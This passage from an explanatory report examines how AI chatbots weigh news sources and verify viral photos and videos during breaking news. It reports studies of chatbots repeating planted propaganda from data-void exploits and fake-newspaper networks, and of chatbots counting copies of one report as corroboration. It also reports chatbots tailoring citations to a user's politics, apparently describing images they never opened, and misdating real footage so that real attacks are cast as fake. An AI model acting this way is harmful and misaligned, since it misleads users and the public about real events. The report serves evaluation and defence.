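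Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score with the label is less impressive because it also rejected every true claim that carried the label. It had accepted most claims based on one unlabelled report, so it apparently treated the label as a warning, when it should have counted the three reports as one.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models preferred credible sources until a less credible one repeated its claim. Instructions didn't fully restore the preference, but additional training did. This suggests that prompting alone is a weak remedy, though newer models may do better.

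Removing the copies before the model reads the results seems more reliable. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only the earliest report from each group of copies. This lowered the models' acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and of true claims by at most about 4 points. A mechanical rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let in 57% of the copied lies, because a detector that catches 92% of copies will miss at least one of ten copies 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The rule then counts the missed copy as a second source.

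Real chatbots have made the same mistake. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 of them whether flight data showed that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran. The claim was false and had first appeared six days earlier, but six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the story.

### Using partisan outlets

A partisan outlet may be the only one with a reporter at the port, and it may also want readers to reach a certain conclusion. Suppose an opposition newspaper interviews the crane operator. Its factual report is that the operator, whom it names, saw a drone at 03:40. The editors also choose which other facts to include, and they mention two earlier security lapses but not the fuel leak that port inspectors recorded last month. Finally, they offer an interpretation, that government negligence invited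 the attack.

Each of these needs a different check. The model can test the factual report by looking for footage or another interview with the same man. To judge the choice of facts, it has to read other sources and see what the article left out. The interpretation is an opinion about the government and is not evidence of what exploded.

Models seem to be good at extracting facts from partisan articles. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of political articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning outlets were broadly accurate and reduced political bias. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which chatbots restricted to left-leaning or right-leaning outlets mostly reached the same verdicts. But a summary can't include the fuel leak if the article never mentioned it. Removing the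 article's angry adjectives may even make a one-sided selection of facts harder to notice.

#### Four policies

Suppose that by 06:00 the port authority has confirmed an explosion but has not given a cause. A pro-government broadcaster has quoted an unnamed official who blames a fuel leak, and the opposition newspaper has published its interview. A developer could choose among at least four policies that would lead to different replies.

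| Policy | What the user would read |
|---|---|
| Exclude partisan outlets | "The port authority has confirmed an explosion but hasn't given a cause." |
| Use them with attribution | "The port authority hasn't given a cause. A crane operator told an opposition newspaper that he saw a drone. A pro-government broadcaster quotes an unnamed official who blames a fuel leak." |
| Pair opposed outlets | "Opposition media blame a drone, while pro-government media blame a fuel leak." |
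| Prefer primary records | "The port authority's statement gives no cause. Inspectors recorded a fuel leak at the port last month." |

Exclusion makes most sense for outlets that invent stories, since a page the model never reads can't mislead it. It is also predictable and easy to audit. Excluding every partisan outlet, however, would discard the only named witness. Somebody also has to draw up the list, and in a country where every large outlet supports a party, there may be almost no sources left. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a study from Iceland, describes the choice between approved sources and the open web as a trade-off between coverage and trust.

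With attribution, a chatbot can include the witness's account and say which newspaper interviewed him, so the user can decide how far to discount it. This works less well for someone abroad who has never heard of the newspaper, or for someone who skims the reply and remembers only the mention of a drone. Because attribution still publicizes fabricated stories, it is better suited to outlets that slant the news than to those that make it up.

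Pairing is better than reading one side because an outlet often publishes the facts that its opponents leave out. But it can create false balance by presenting two claims as equally well supported when they aren't. The reply in the table doesn't mention that one account has a named eyewitness and the other an unnamed official. The paired sources also may not be independent, since two opposing outlets can build opposite stories on the same post.

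Chatbots do sometimes create false balance. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* examined 34 chatbot answers from April 2025 that cited websites in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. Four answers used the sites to support false claims. About a third of the other 30 said there were "conflicting reports", which put known propaganda sites on a level with real news organisations.

Primary records, such as inspection reports, court filings and original footage, give intermediaries the fewest chances to distort the facts. But they often don't exist in the first hours, and models can misread them, as when a record of last month's leak leads them to overestimate the likelihood of an accident. Official records also come from organisations with their own interests. A ministry's statement is first-hand evidence of what the ministry claims, but the ministry may know no more about the cause than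 a journalist does, or may have a reason to hide it.

For breaking news, attributing claims to their sources is probably the best default, with primary records added as they appear. A developer can limit exclusion to outlets that have fabricated stories or impersonated others, whatever their politics. Pairing opposing sources is useful when each side has evidence or when the disagreement is itself the news.

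### Which outlets chatbots cite

None of these policies helps with pages that never reach the model. Every question in the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC article, but Grok 4 cited the BBC in only 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers to keep out of much of its site and has threatened legal action against firms that ignore this. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's higher rate may reflect looser crawling practices more than a better search engine.

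Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly, so other outlets must have carried most of the facts. The user gets the right answer but not the name of the organisation that may have done the reporting, which makes the claim harder to trace. The user also can't infer much about an outlet's quality from a missing citation. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by a British think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, that found no BBC articles among ChatGPT's sources for UK news.

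Chatbots cite English pages ahead of local ones, and not only for Hindi questions. English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, compared with 2.5% for the *Hindustan Times*, which is itself in English, and 2.2% for the Hindi broadcaster Aaj Tak. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet. Chatbots can also overlook local outlets that publish in English. Abu-Fadel mentions a study in which Microsoft's Copilot often bypassed regional news sites in Australia. In the port example, a chatbot is most likely to miss the radio station's page, which has the only eyewitness account.

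Each model also favoured particular sources. Claude cited Aaj Tak several times a day for Hindi questions but cited no *Guardian* articles in four of the six language groups. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions and also often cited the Arabic service of RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Where a government controls the press, the language of the question can change the answer. Huo describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the pattern was similar for other countries with little media freedom.

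#### Political slant in citations

Researchers usually measure an outlet's slant by its audience. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) collected 366,087 citations, only 9% of which led to news outlets. It scored each outlet from −1, if mainly Democrats shared its articles, to +1, if mainly Republicans did. Such a score describes an outlet's readers and can be misleading about any one article, since a plain factual report may still appeal mostly to one party.

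The Icelandic study compared the audiences of cited outlets with the whole population. Of 153 citations that it could match to a national media survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, didn't appear in any of 287 answers. The sample covered only nine outlets, so one or two popular sites could account for much of the rightward lean. Still, the study shows that citations can lean right, although critics of AI companies often assume that they lean left.

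Users can unintentionally shift the political balance of the sources a chatbot cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave AI agents a pool of articles to cite, and their citations shifted to the right when the user identified as a Republican or expressed distrust of the media. Such tailoring might suit someone who wants reading suggestions. But a user's party has no bearing on which sources are best for a question about what exploded at a port, and a model that takes it into account will give people of different parties different evidence about the same event.

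Credible citations don't guarantee a correct answer either. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation, and Perplexity cited the most credible sources. But beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that Perplexity repeated false claims in 46.67% of its answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the second-worst result among ten chatbots.

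### Stories planted for search tools

Someone who wants chatbots to spread a false story can publish it where the chatbots' searches will find it. This works best in a data void, a subject on which searches find little or no reliable material. Breaking news creates such voids because people start searching before reporters have established the facts. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, when false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information.

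Guerra and colleagues chose 56 subjects that lacked good sources, published a web page of their own about each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Material from these pages turned up in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a link. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the pages included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference, so users can't protect themselves just by sounding doubtful. Because of how the subjects were chosen, the rate for ordinary news questions should be much lower than 31%.

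Researchers disagree about how much the volume of propaganda matters. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or more than 17,000 articles per claim. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers and warned that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web.

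*LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenged this conclusion. Its researchers, working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that no reputable outlet had covered. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

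Thirteen questions are too few to show whether the main problem is the volume of the network's pages or the scarcity of reliable ones, but the answer affects what a developer should do. Blocking the network's sites would solve most of a volume problem. It would not be enough if the problem is scarcity, because new sites will fill the next gap in reliable coverage, so the model also needs to abstain when its search finds nothing trustworthy. Scarcity is the more serious problem for breaking news, because every story begins with few reliable pages.

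Planted stories can also appear corroborated when one network publishes them on several sites, because a model that counts outlet names would treat five sites as five confirmations. In 2024 NewsGuard described 167 websites that posed as local American newspapers and belonged to a network run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Axios's *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that when NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts about the network's stories, they repeated Russian disinformation 32% of the time and often cited the fake papers as reliable.

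### The NPR and NewsGuard test

The July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard had more encouraging results. It used 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers asked the chatbots about each one twice, once neutrally ("Did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("Why did this happen?"). Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled.

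NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a fail, and anything in between was muddled. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims and failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%), which leaves roughly 30 muddled answers. Meta AI's answer about *Le Point* was muddled because it presented the story as real reporting and only later mentioned that it had found no official confirmation.

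Search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%. NPR was lenient with them, since a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine false links and one good one would pass, although many users would never click the good one. This leniency makes the chatbots' lead more convincing, but all 300 results came from only 15 narratives, so a few unusual stories could have produced much of the gap.

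The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. NPR collected 62 summaries, most of which debunked the claims. Google's appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft, so repeating the test now would overstate how well Bing does.

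#### Why earlier tests looked worse

Eleven months earlier, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but the two tests also differed in almost every other way.

| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including Perplexity and Inflection's Pi | Six, without Perplexity or Pi |
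| Questions | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading |
| Age of the claims | Spreading that month | Up to seven months |
| Subjects | Politics, health, world affairs and companies | Foreign propaganda |
| Result | 35% repeated the claim | 7% failed completely, about 75% debunked it |

The choice of chatbots explains only a little. Pi and Perplexity scored worst in 2025, but the average without them would still have been about 31%. ChatGPT and Meta AI, which NPR also tested, each repeated false claims 40% of the time.

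The malicious questions probably matter more. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes them as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is not how someone checking a rumour behaves. If a third of the questions were malicious and 60% of those succeeded, for example, a failure rate of 22.5% on the others would give an average of 35%. NewsGuard defends these questions on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories. That is a good reason to ask them, but including them makes the combined figure a poor estimate of what an honest user would see.

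The age of the claims, however, makes NewsGuard's test the more realistic one for breaking news. By July 2026, reporters and fact-checkers had had months to examine some of NPR's narratives. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had addressed. Fact-checkers will almost never have addressed a rumour from the past hour.

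Results also vary from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which counts both false answers and refusals as failures, reports that the failure rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The rate rose to 35% in August. Models are unlikely to have improved and then deteriorated that quickly, so the particular claims tested each month must make a large difference.

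NPR asked its questions only in English. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, again counting refusals as failures. A user who asks in Russian about a Russian attack may get much worse answers than NPR did.

### Signs that source weighing has failed

A reviewer who doesn't know what happened at the port can still find many of these failures by opening the links and asking the question again in slightly different ways.

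| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Several links share one origin | Follow the credits, and look for the same quotation or figure on every page |
| The answer states an accusation without its author | Look for the person or organisation that made it, and for whether they could have known |
| The cited outlet never published the story | Search the outlet's own site, since the page may be an imitation |
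| The answer mentions "conflicting reports" | List the evidence for each side, and see whether one side has any |
| The sources change with the user's politics | Ask the same question as a supporter of each party |
| No local outlet appears | Search in the local language for reporters who were at the scene |

Developers can test whether a model counts copies of one report as separate evidence. They give it a report that blames a drone and ask how likely a drone attack is, then ask again with the same report under three different outlet names, and again with three rewritten versions. The model's estimate should barely change. They should then add an interview with a second eyewitness to check that the model becomes more confident when it should, since it may have merely learned to ignore additional pages.

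## Judging viral posts, photographs and video

Chatbots seem to be much worse at judging images and videos than written claims. During the 2026 football World Cup, the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es and the University of Jaén studied Grok's replies on X about 46 viral items. Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026) reports that Grok was right in 69 of 72 answers about written claims (95.8%), but in 121 of 245 answers about images and videos (49.4%). The written claims included text in screenshots, so Grok could read image files but had trouble working out what a scene showed.

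A few items attracted many of the answers, so these percentages are less certain than they look. Overall accuracy was 59.9% across all answers but 66.8% when each item counted equally. Grok also replied to only 107 of the 278 questions that the researchers posted themselves.

### Why "is this real?" is hard to answer

In the station example, a user who asks whether the shaky video is real may want to know whether a camera recorded it, or whether it shows today's explosion. A clip of a real explosion in another country is genuine footage, but it doesn't show today's explosion. Even a detector that caught every AI image would not flag old footage reposted as new. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of 600 AI images and 638 real photographs for testing image detectors, relies on human reviewers to separate fabricated pictures from genuine ones with false captions.

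Old clips are common in breaking news. Full Fact's list of false claims from the 2026 Middle East war includes clips of a 2015 apartment fire, presented as an Iranian attack on Dubai, and of a large fireball from before the war, presented as an attack on the US embassy in Saudi Arabia.

The model may also receive very little of the item. If the user pastes a link, the app may fetch only the post's text, or nothing. If the user uploads a video, the model may get only a few still frames without sound. Screenshots and compression remove fine detail, and often the file's record of when and where the picture was taken.

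Finally, a search may find no page about the item because none has been published yet. A search for a new video will usually find reports about the event instead, and a model can wrongly treat those as evidence about the video. Reliable reports that missiles hit a city make a clip of a burning building plausible, but they would be just as true if the clip came from somewhere else.

### What a human verifier checks

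*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises newsrooms to trace a picture's origin, search for earlier copies, work out where it was taken and contact local witnesses. A chatbot can do some of this if its developer gives it the right tools.

| Check | What a person does | What a chatbot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest copy | Searches with the picture itself, or with several video frames, and opens the oldest matches | The same with an image-search tool; otherwise it can only search for words |
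| Place | Matches buildings, signs and road layouts with maps and street photographs | Read signs and suggest places, but it needs maps or reference pictures to confirm one |
| Time | Compares the weather, shadows, damage and upload times with dated records | Compare visible details with dated pages, if it can find them |
| Signs of generation | Looks for a disclosure, an invisible watermark, a signed editing history or visual faults | Read a disclosure, and use detection tools if it has them |
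| People at the scene | Calls the photographer, witnesses or police | Look for interviews that someone has already published |

#### Earlier copies

A reverse image search uses the picture itself as the query. It is often the most useful check for recycled footage, because a copy from last year proves that the video doesn't show today's explosion. The model still has to open the match and compare the two, since many burning buildings look alike. *EviScene* (2026) describes an AI agent for checking images whose model is instructed to treat search results as unverified candidates. The paper also distinguishes reverse image search from keyword image search, which never uploads the user's picture.

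Finding no earlier copies of an image proves little, because a photograph taken five minutes ago and an image generated five minutes ago both have none. *EviScene* therefore instructs the model to treat an empty result as showing only that the particular query found nothing.

#### Place and time

A verifier might confirm that the video shows the right station by matching the roofline and platform signs to older photographs. A single clue is rarely enough. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok placed a real video from Tehran in Italy because of the "Italian tricolor flags" along the road. Iran's flag has the same three colours. A second clue that fitted only one of the two countries, such as the writing on a road sign, could have prevented the error.

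Confirming the location doesn't establish when the footage was shot, because the same station may have had a fire two years ago. To date the footage, the verifier needs a visible detail that has changed since then, such as a new sign or scaffolding, or other footage from today that shows the same damage.

#### Signs of generation

Verifiers have software for detecting fakes. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a toolkit with image forensics, detectors for synthetic images and a database of known fakes. It can also read C2PA records, which store a file's origin and editing history in a standard format. A valid record can be strong evidence, but a missing one means little because many cameras don't create these records and many websites remove them.

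A chatbot without such tools can only judge how the picture looks. In the World Cup study, 81 of Grok's 127 wrong or partly wrong answers came from failing to notice that the item had been altered or generated. In one case, Grok said an AI-generated video of a dog in a Brazil shirt was real.

A photo edited with AI may still show a real event, because people use AI to sharpen genuine photographs. If the station photo has an AI-enhancement label, the model should tell the user and then look for the unedited version.

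Finding an original can settle a dispute about small details. In September 2026, an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called it authentic and argued that details such as the utensils in Elon Musk's hand were genuine. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence. The news site Gizmodo compared the picture with the original from the photo agency Getty. That comparison is better evidence than any opinion about the details.

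### The Glasgow fire

On 8 March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for eight days. RTÉ reports that a Turkish-language account on X posted a video of the fire and claimed it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack.

When users asked Grok about the video, it replied that firefighters were tackling "a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and that the scene was consistent with reports of falling missile debris. Those reports could explain a fire in Tel Aviv, but they were not evidence that this fire was there. Grok later changed its answer to a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, which was still the wrong city and now also the wrong year.

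Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how its staff identified the scene by matching the clip to a Vyro Media video that the BBC had also used. They also checked a genuine photograph of the fire because Grok had repeatedly told another user it was AI-generated. They traced the photograph to a street near the station and compared its details with other pictures and reports. Their article came out the day after the fire.

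Other chatbots also got the video wrong. ChatGPT told Full Fact that the clip matched footage from the Israeli outlet N12, dated 26 October 2024, of a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also dated the footage to October 2024. The two models may have relied on the same mistaken source. ChatGPT's answer looked carefully researched because it gave an outlet, a date and a street. Developers should require a model to link to the earlier copy whenever it claims to have found one, so that the user can compare the two videos.

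A fifteen-minute-old video of the fire might have had no match online. But the model could still have searched for large fires in other cities that day, since only the caption linked the video to Tel Aviv. If that search had also failed, the model should have said it couldn't tell where the video came from.

#### When a chatbot denies a real event

Mistakes about genuine footage can also make people doubt a real attack. On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff members. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok said videos from the site showed a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that pictures of the victims' graves came from Jakarta, Indonesia. RTÉ describes another answer that placed footage in Kabul in 2021. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) found that Grok gave three conflicting accounts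 of one video of the attack.

Some X users were already claiming that the strike hadn't happened and that the footage was propaganda, and these answers seemed to support them. Wrongly calling footage old can therefore do as much harm as wrongly calling it real, even though it sounds more cautious. A model should find an earlier copy of the footage before calling it old.

### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact began testing chatbots regularly in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication. In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors, 33 in answers given before publication and six in answers given after.

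Full Fact's list of the 33 earlier errors includes several kinds of mistake.

| What the chatbot got wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| Accepted a fabricated or edited picture or video as real | 14 |
| Gave genuine pictures or footage the wrong place, date or event, or called them AI-generated | 11 |
| Accepted footage from a video game or television series as news | 2 |
| Made a false statement about a written claim or document | 6 |

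Better detection of AI images could have prevented many of the 14 errors in the first row. It would have prevented few of the 11 in the second, because avoiding most of those required finding out where and when someone filmed a real scene. For example, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a September 2025 march for one in May 2026 by the same movement.

Full Fact counted 39 items that at least one model got wrong, but it doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. It also tested claims that its reporters had chosen to check, many of which were false, so the trial can't show how well chatbots handle the ordinary posts that users ask about.

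#### The companies' objections

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested the developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. The second objection is important because a model can't inspect a picture if it can't open the link. When asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described "the East Lancs car boot sale". These answers suggest that the models may not have seen the image.

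If so, the trial is weaker evidence of how well these models analyse images, but it still shows a serious fault. Many users paste links, and a model that can't open one should ask for a screenshot or the file. If it invents a description instead, the user can't tell that it never saw the picture.

Google objected that the trial used outdated models, though Full Fact said one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from Google's most recent generation. Google also said that the trial accessed the models through a channel most people don't use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks of the claims were already online, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier. X did not comment.

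A better trial would test each model once with the link and once with the file. Errors that occur only with the link would point to a problem with access. The remaining errors would show how well the model judges the content itself.

### Asking again after a fact check appears

Publishing a fact check often helped in Full Fact's trial, but not always. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window corrected themselves. When Full Fact repeated its question about an AI image of Earth purportedly from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check, while two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok kept accepting a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. It corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

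An earlier study shows how quickly a correction attached to a post can take effect. In June 2025, during the first days of a war between Israel and Iran, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 130,000 Grok posts about the conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that almost half of them concerned misinformation and verification. DFRLab didn't grade all the posts, so the study gives no overall error rate. Its most useful numbers come from one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had over 6.8 million views.

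Users tagged Grok under that video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Its answers sometimes changed within the same minute. In some replies it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and in some it cited text that wasn't in the video. Before a correction appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

The correction was a Community Note. X users write and rate these notes, and X displays a note if enough raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 pm, and by 2:40 Grok was citing it. Grok used the note 67 times to reject the video, although a few later replies still treated the footage as real.

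Grok also draws on fact checks from elsewhere on the web. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counted Grok's mentions of Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, during the 2026 war. They rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day, and reached 560 by 8 April. The count doesn't measure how many of the answers were right. In the World Cup study, Maldita.es found no appreciable improvement once its own fact checks were online.

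These results may differ because some corrections are easier for a chatbot to find than others. A Community Note appears under the post the user is asking about, but the chatbot has to search for a fact check on another website, and a picture doesn't contain the words needed for that search. Some fact-checkers also make their work harder to find by blocking AI companies' crawlers. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked them and 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

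A developer could match each uploaded image against a database of known fakes, as the browser toolkit does. This would catch old fakes reliably, but not new ones, because nobody has checked them yet.

### Fact-check requests on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of people asking chatbots about posts, and covers requests on X from February to September 2025. The latest version, which has two more authors, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity. Other versions put the total at 1,671,841 and almost 1.4 million, so the count depends on how the researchers define a request. Indicator, which covers online deception, reports that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

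#### Agreement with fact-checkers

The researchers judged the answers by comparing them with human fact-checkers' ratings, and also measured how often the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The result changed between versions, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites the latest one.

| Version | Posts | Grok and a fact-checker agreed | Fact-checkers agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
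| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the later version, the gap had almost disappeared, probably in part because the sample was larger. With 100 posts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The two versions may also have tested different set-ups. The 54.5% is for the bot that replies on X, while Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to Grok-3, the underlying model. In the February version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the developer interface than as a bot on X.

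Agreement of 57.9% doesn't mean that Grok was right 57.9% of the time. Suppose every post is either true or false, and each fact-checker is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.593

This gives *q* ≈ 0.72, so even a model that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only about 72% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a model that agreed 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. Real ratings are more complicated, so 68% is only an illustration. The study supports the narrower conclusion that, on posts professionals found hard to judge, Grok-3 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another.

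The bots also often disagreed with each other. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. For 13.6%, one called the post true and the other false.

#### Who asks, and whom they believe

People who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both groups were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often. This could make a bot look biased even if it applied the same standard to every post. To detect real bias, a developer would have to compare the bot's verdicts on similar claims from each side.

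The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the chatbots' fact checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

He and colleagues, by contrast, found that a chatbot's politics had little effect on whether people accepted its verdict. Their chatbots had a stated slant but no famous owner. Many Americans have strong views about Grok's owner, Elon Musk, and those views could explain the reactions to Grok, though neither experiment tested this.

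### Answering in front of bystanders

Unlike answers in a private chat, Grok's replies on X are public, so other people may read them without knowing what the user wanted or whether Grok later changed its answer. They may see only a screenshot. Columbia Journalism Review describes how people shared a screenshot of a mistaken Community Note about genuine protest footage before raters had finished judging the note.

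In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. About 77% of users had called on Grok only once. A language model classified 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something and 36.6% as requests for other information.

A chatbot's public mistakes can do harm even if most of its replies have small audiences, because a few spread widely. RTÉ reports that Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza in August 2025 as a picture from Yemen in 2018. The answer spread, and people publicly accused a French lawmaker of disinformation for sharing the genuine photograph. A developer should therefore track how many views wrong answers get, as well as how many wrong answers there are, and post corrections under the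 original replies. Deleting a reply, as happened with Grok's first answer about Glasgow, doesn't inform people who have already read it that it was wrong.

Some people who ask in public aren't looking for an answer. *'Grok, is this true?'*, a study of the 2025 Portuguese elections, concluded that people mostly used Grok as a rhetorical device to make themselves more visible in political debates. Wack and Warren had a language model classify the requests they collected, and it marked 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. A chatbot should answer such requests by addressing the claim without joining in mocking the person who posted it, since sincere readers may also see the reply.

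#### Overlap with Community Notes

Grok mostly answers questions about posts that have no other visible correction. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and narrowed them to 29,294 original posts that were still online. Only 15.6% of these posts had received any Community Note, and 3.3% displayed one. Grok's typical reply came 59 seconds after the question, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

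For most of these posts, a Grok reply was therefore the only check that users could get within minutes. Bobek and colleagues also found limited overlap in their older data, mostly on widely seen posts that people wanted to verify. They describe Grok as an early complement to Community Notes. But Indicator cites a study by Zhou and Hou in which notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Other changes on X could have caused this. If Grok was the cause, it is reducing the supply of notes, which made its answers more accurate in the airport case.

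Only 5% of the answered requests that Wack and Warren collected were about whether a picture or video was authentic, compared with 89.8% about whether a claim was true. However, they searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", so they probably missed many questions about pictures.

#### Confirming that a true post is true

People often ask about posts that turn out to be accurate. When Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Other ways of correcting misinformation rarely confirm that a post is true.

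| Source of the verdicts | Share that confirm the claim |
|---|---|
| Grok, on posts that users asked about | 51.4% |
| Community Notes written on the same posts | 27.3% |
| Community Notes displayed on the same posts | 0% |
| 39 professional fact-checking organisations | 8% |

The figure for X is zero because the platform displays only notes that call a post potentially misleading, although contributors wrote 2,981 notes to confirm that these posts were accurate. Professional fact-checkers confirm a low share of claims partly because they choose which ones to check. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, confirmed 73.7% of the claims in its fact checks.

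Grok's 51.4% depends on its own verdicts, which may be wrong. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Both chatbots could make the same mistake, but if Grok were wrong as often as Perplexity disagreed with it, a large share of the posts would still be true.

Fact checks provide plenty of evidence against fakes but very little in support of genuine posts, so a chatbot usually has to confirm a real photograph from other sources, such as a news agency's archive or footage of the same scene from another angle. In July 2025, Grok told users that a picture of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. The Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana had taken it at a community kitchen in Gaza on 26 July 2025, so the agency's record would have confirmed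 the place and date.

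## Wording the verdict and revising it

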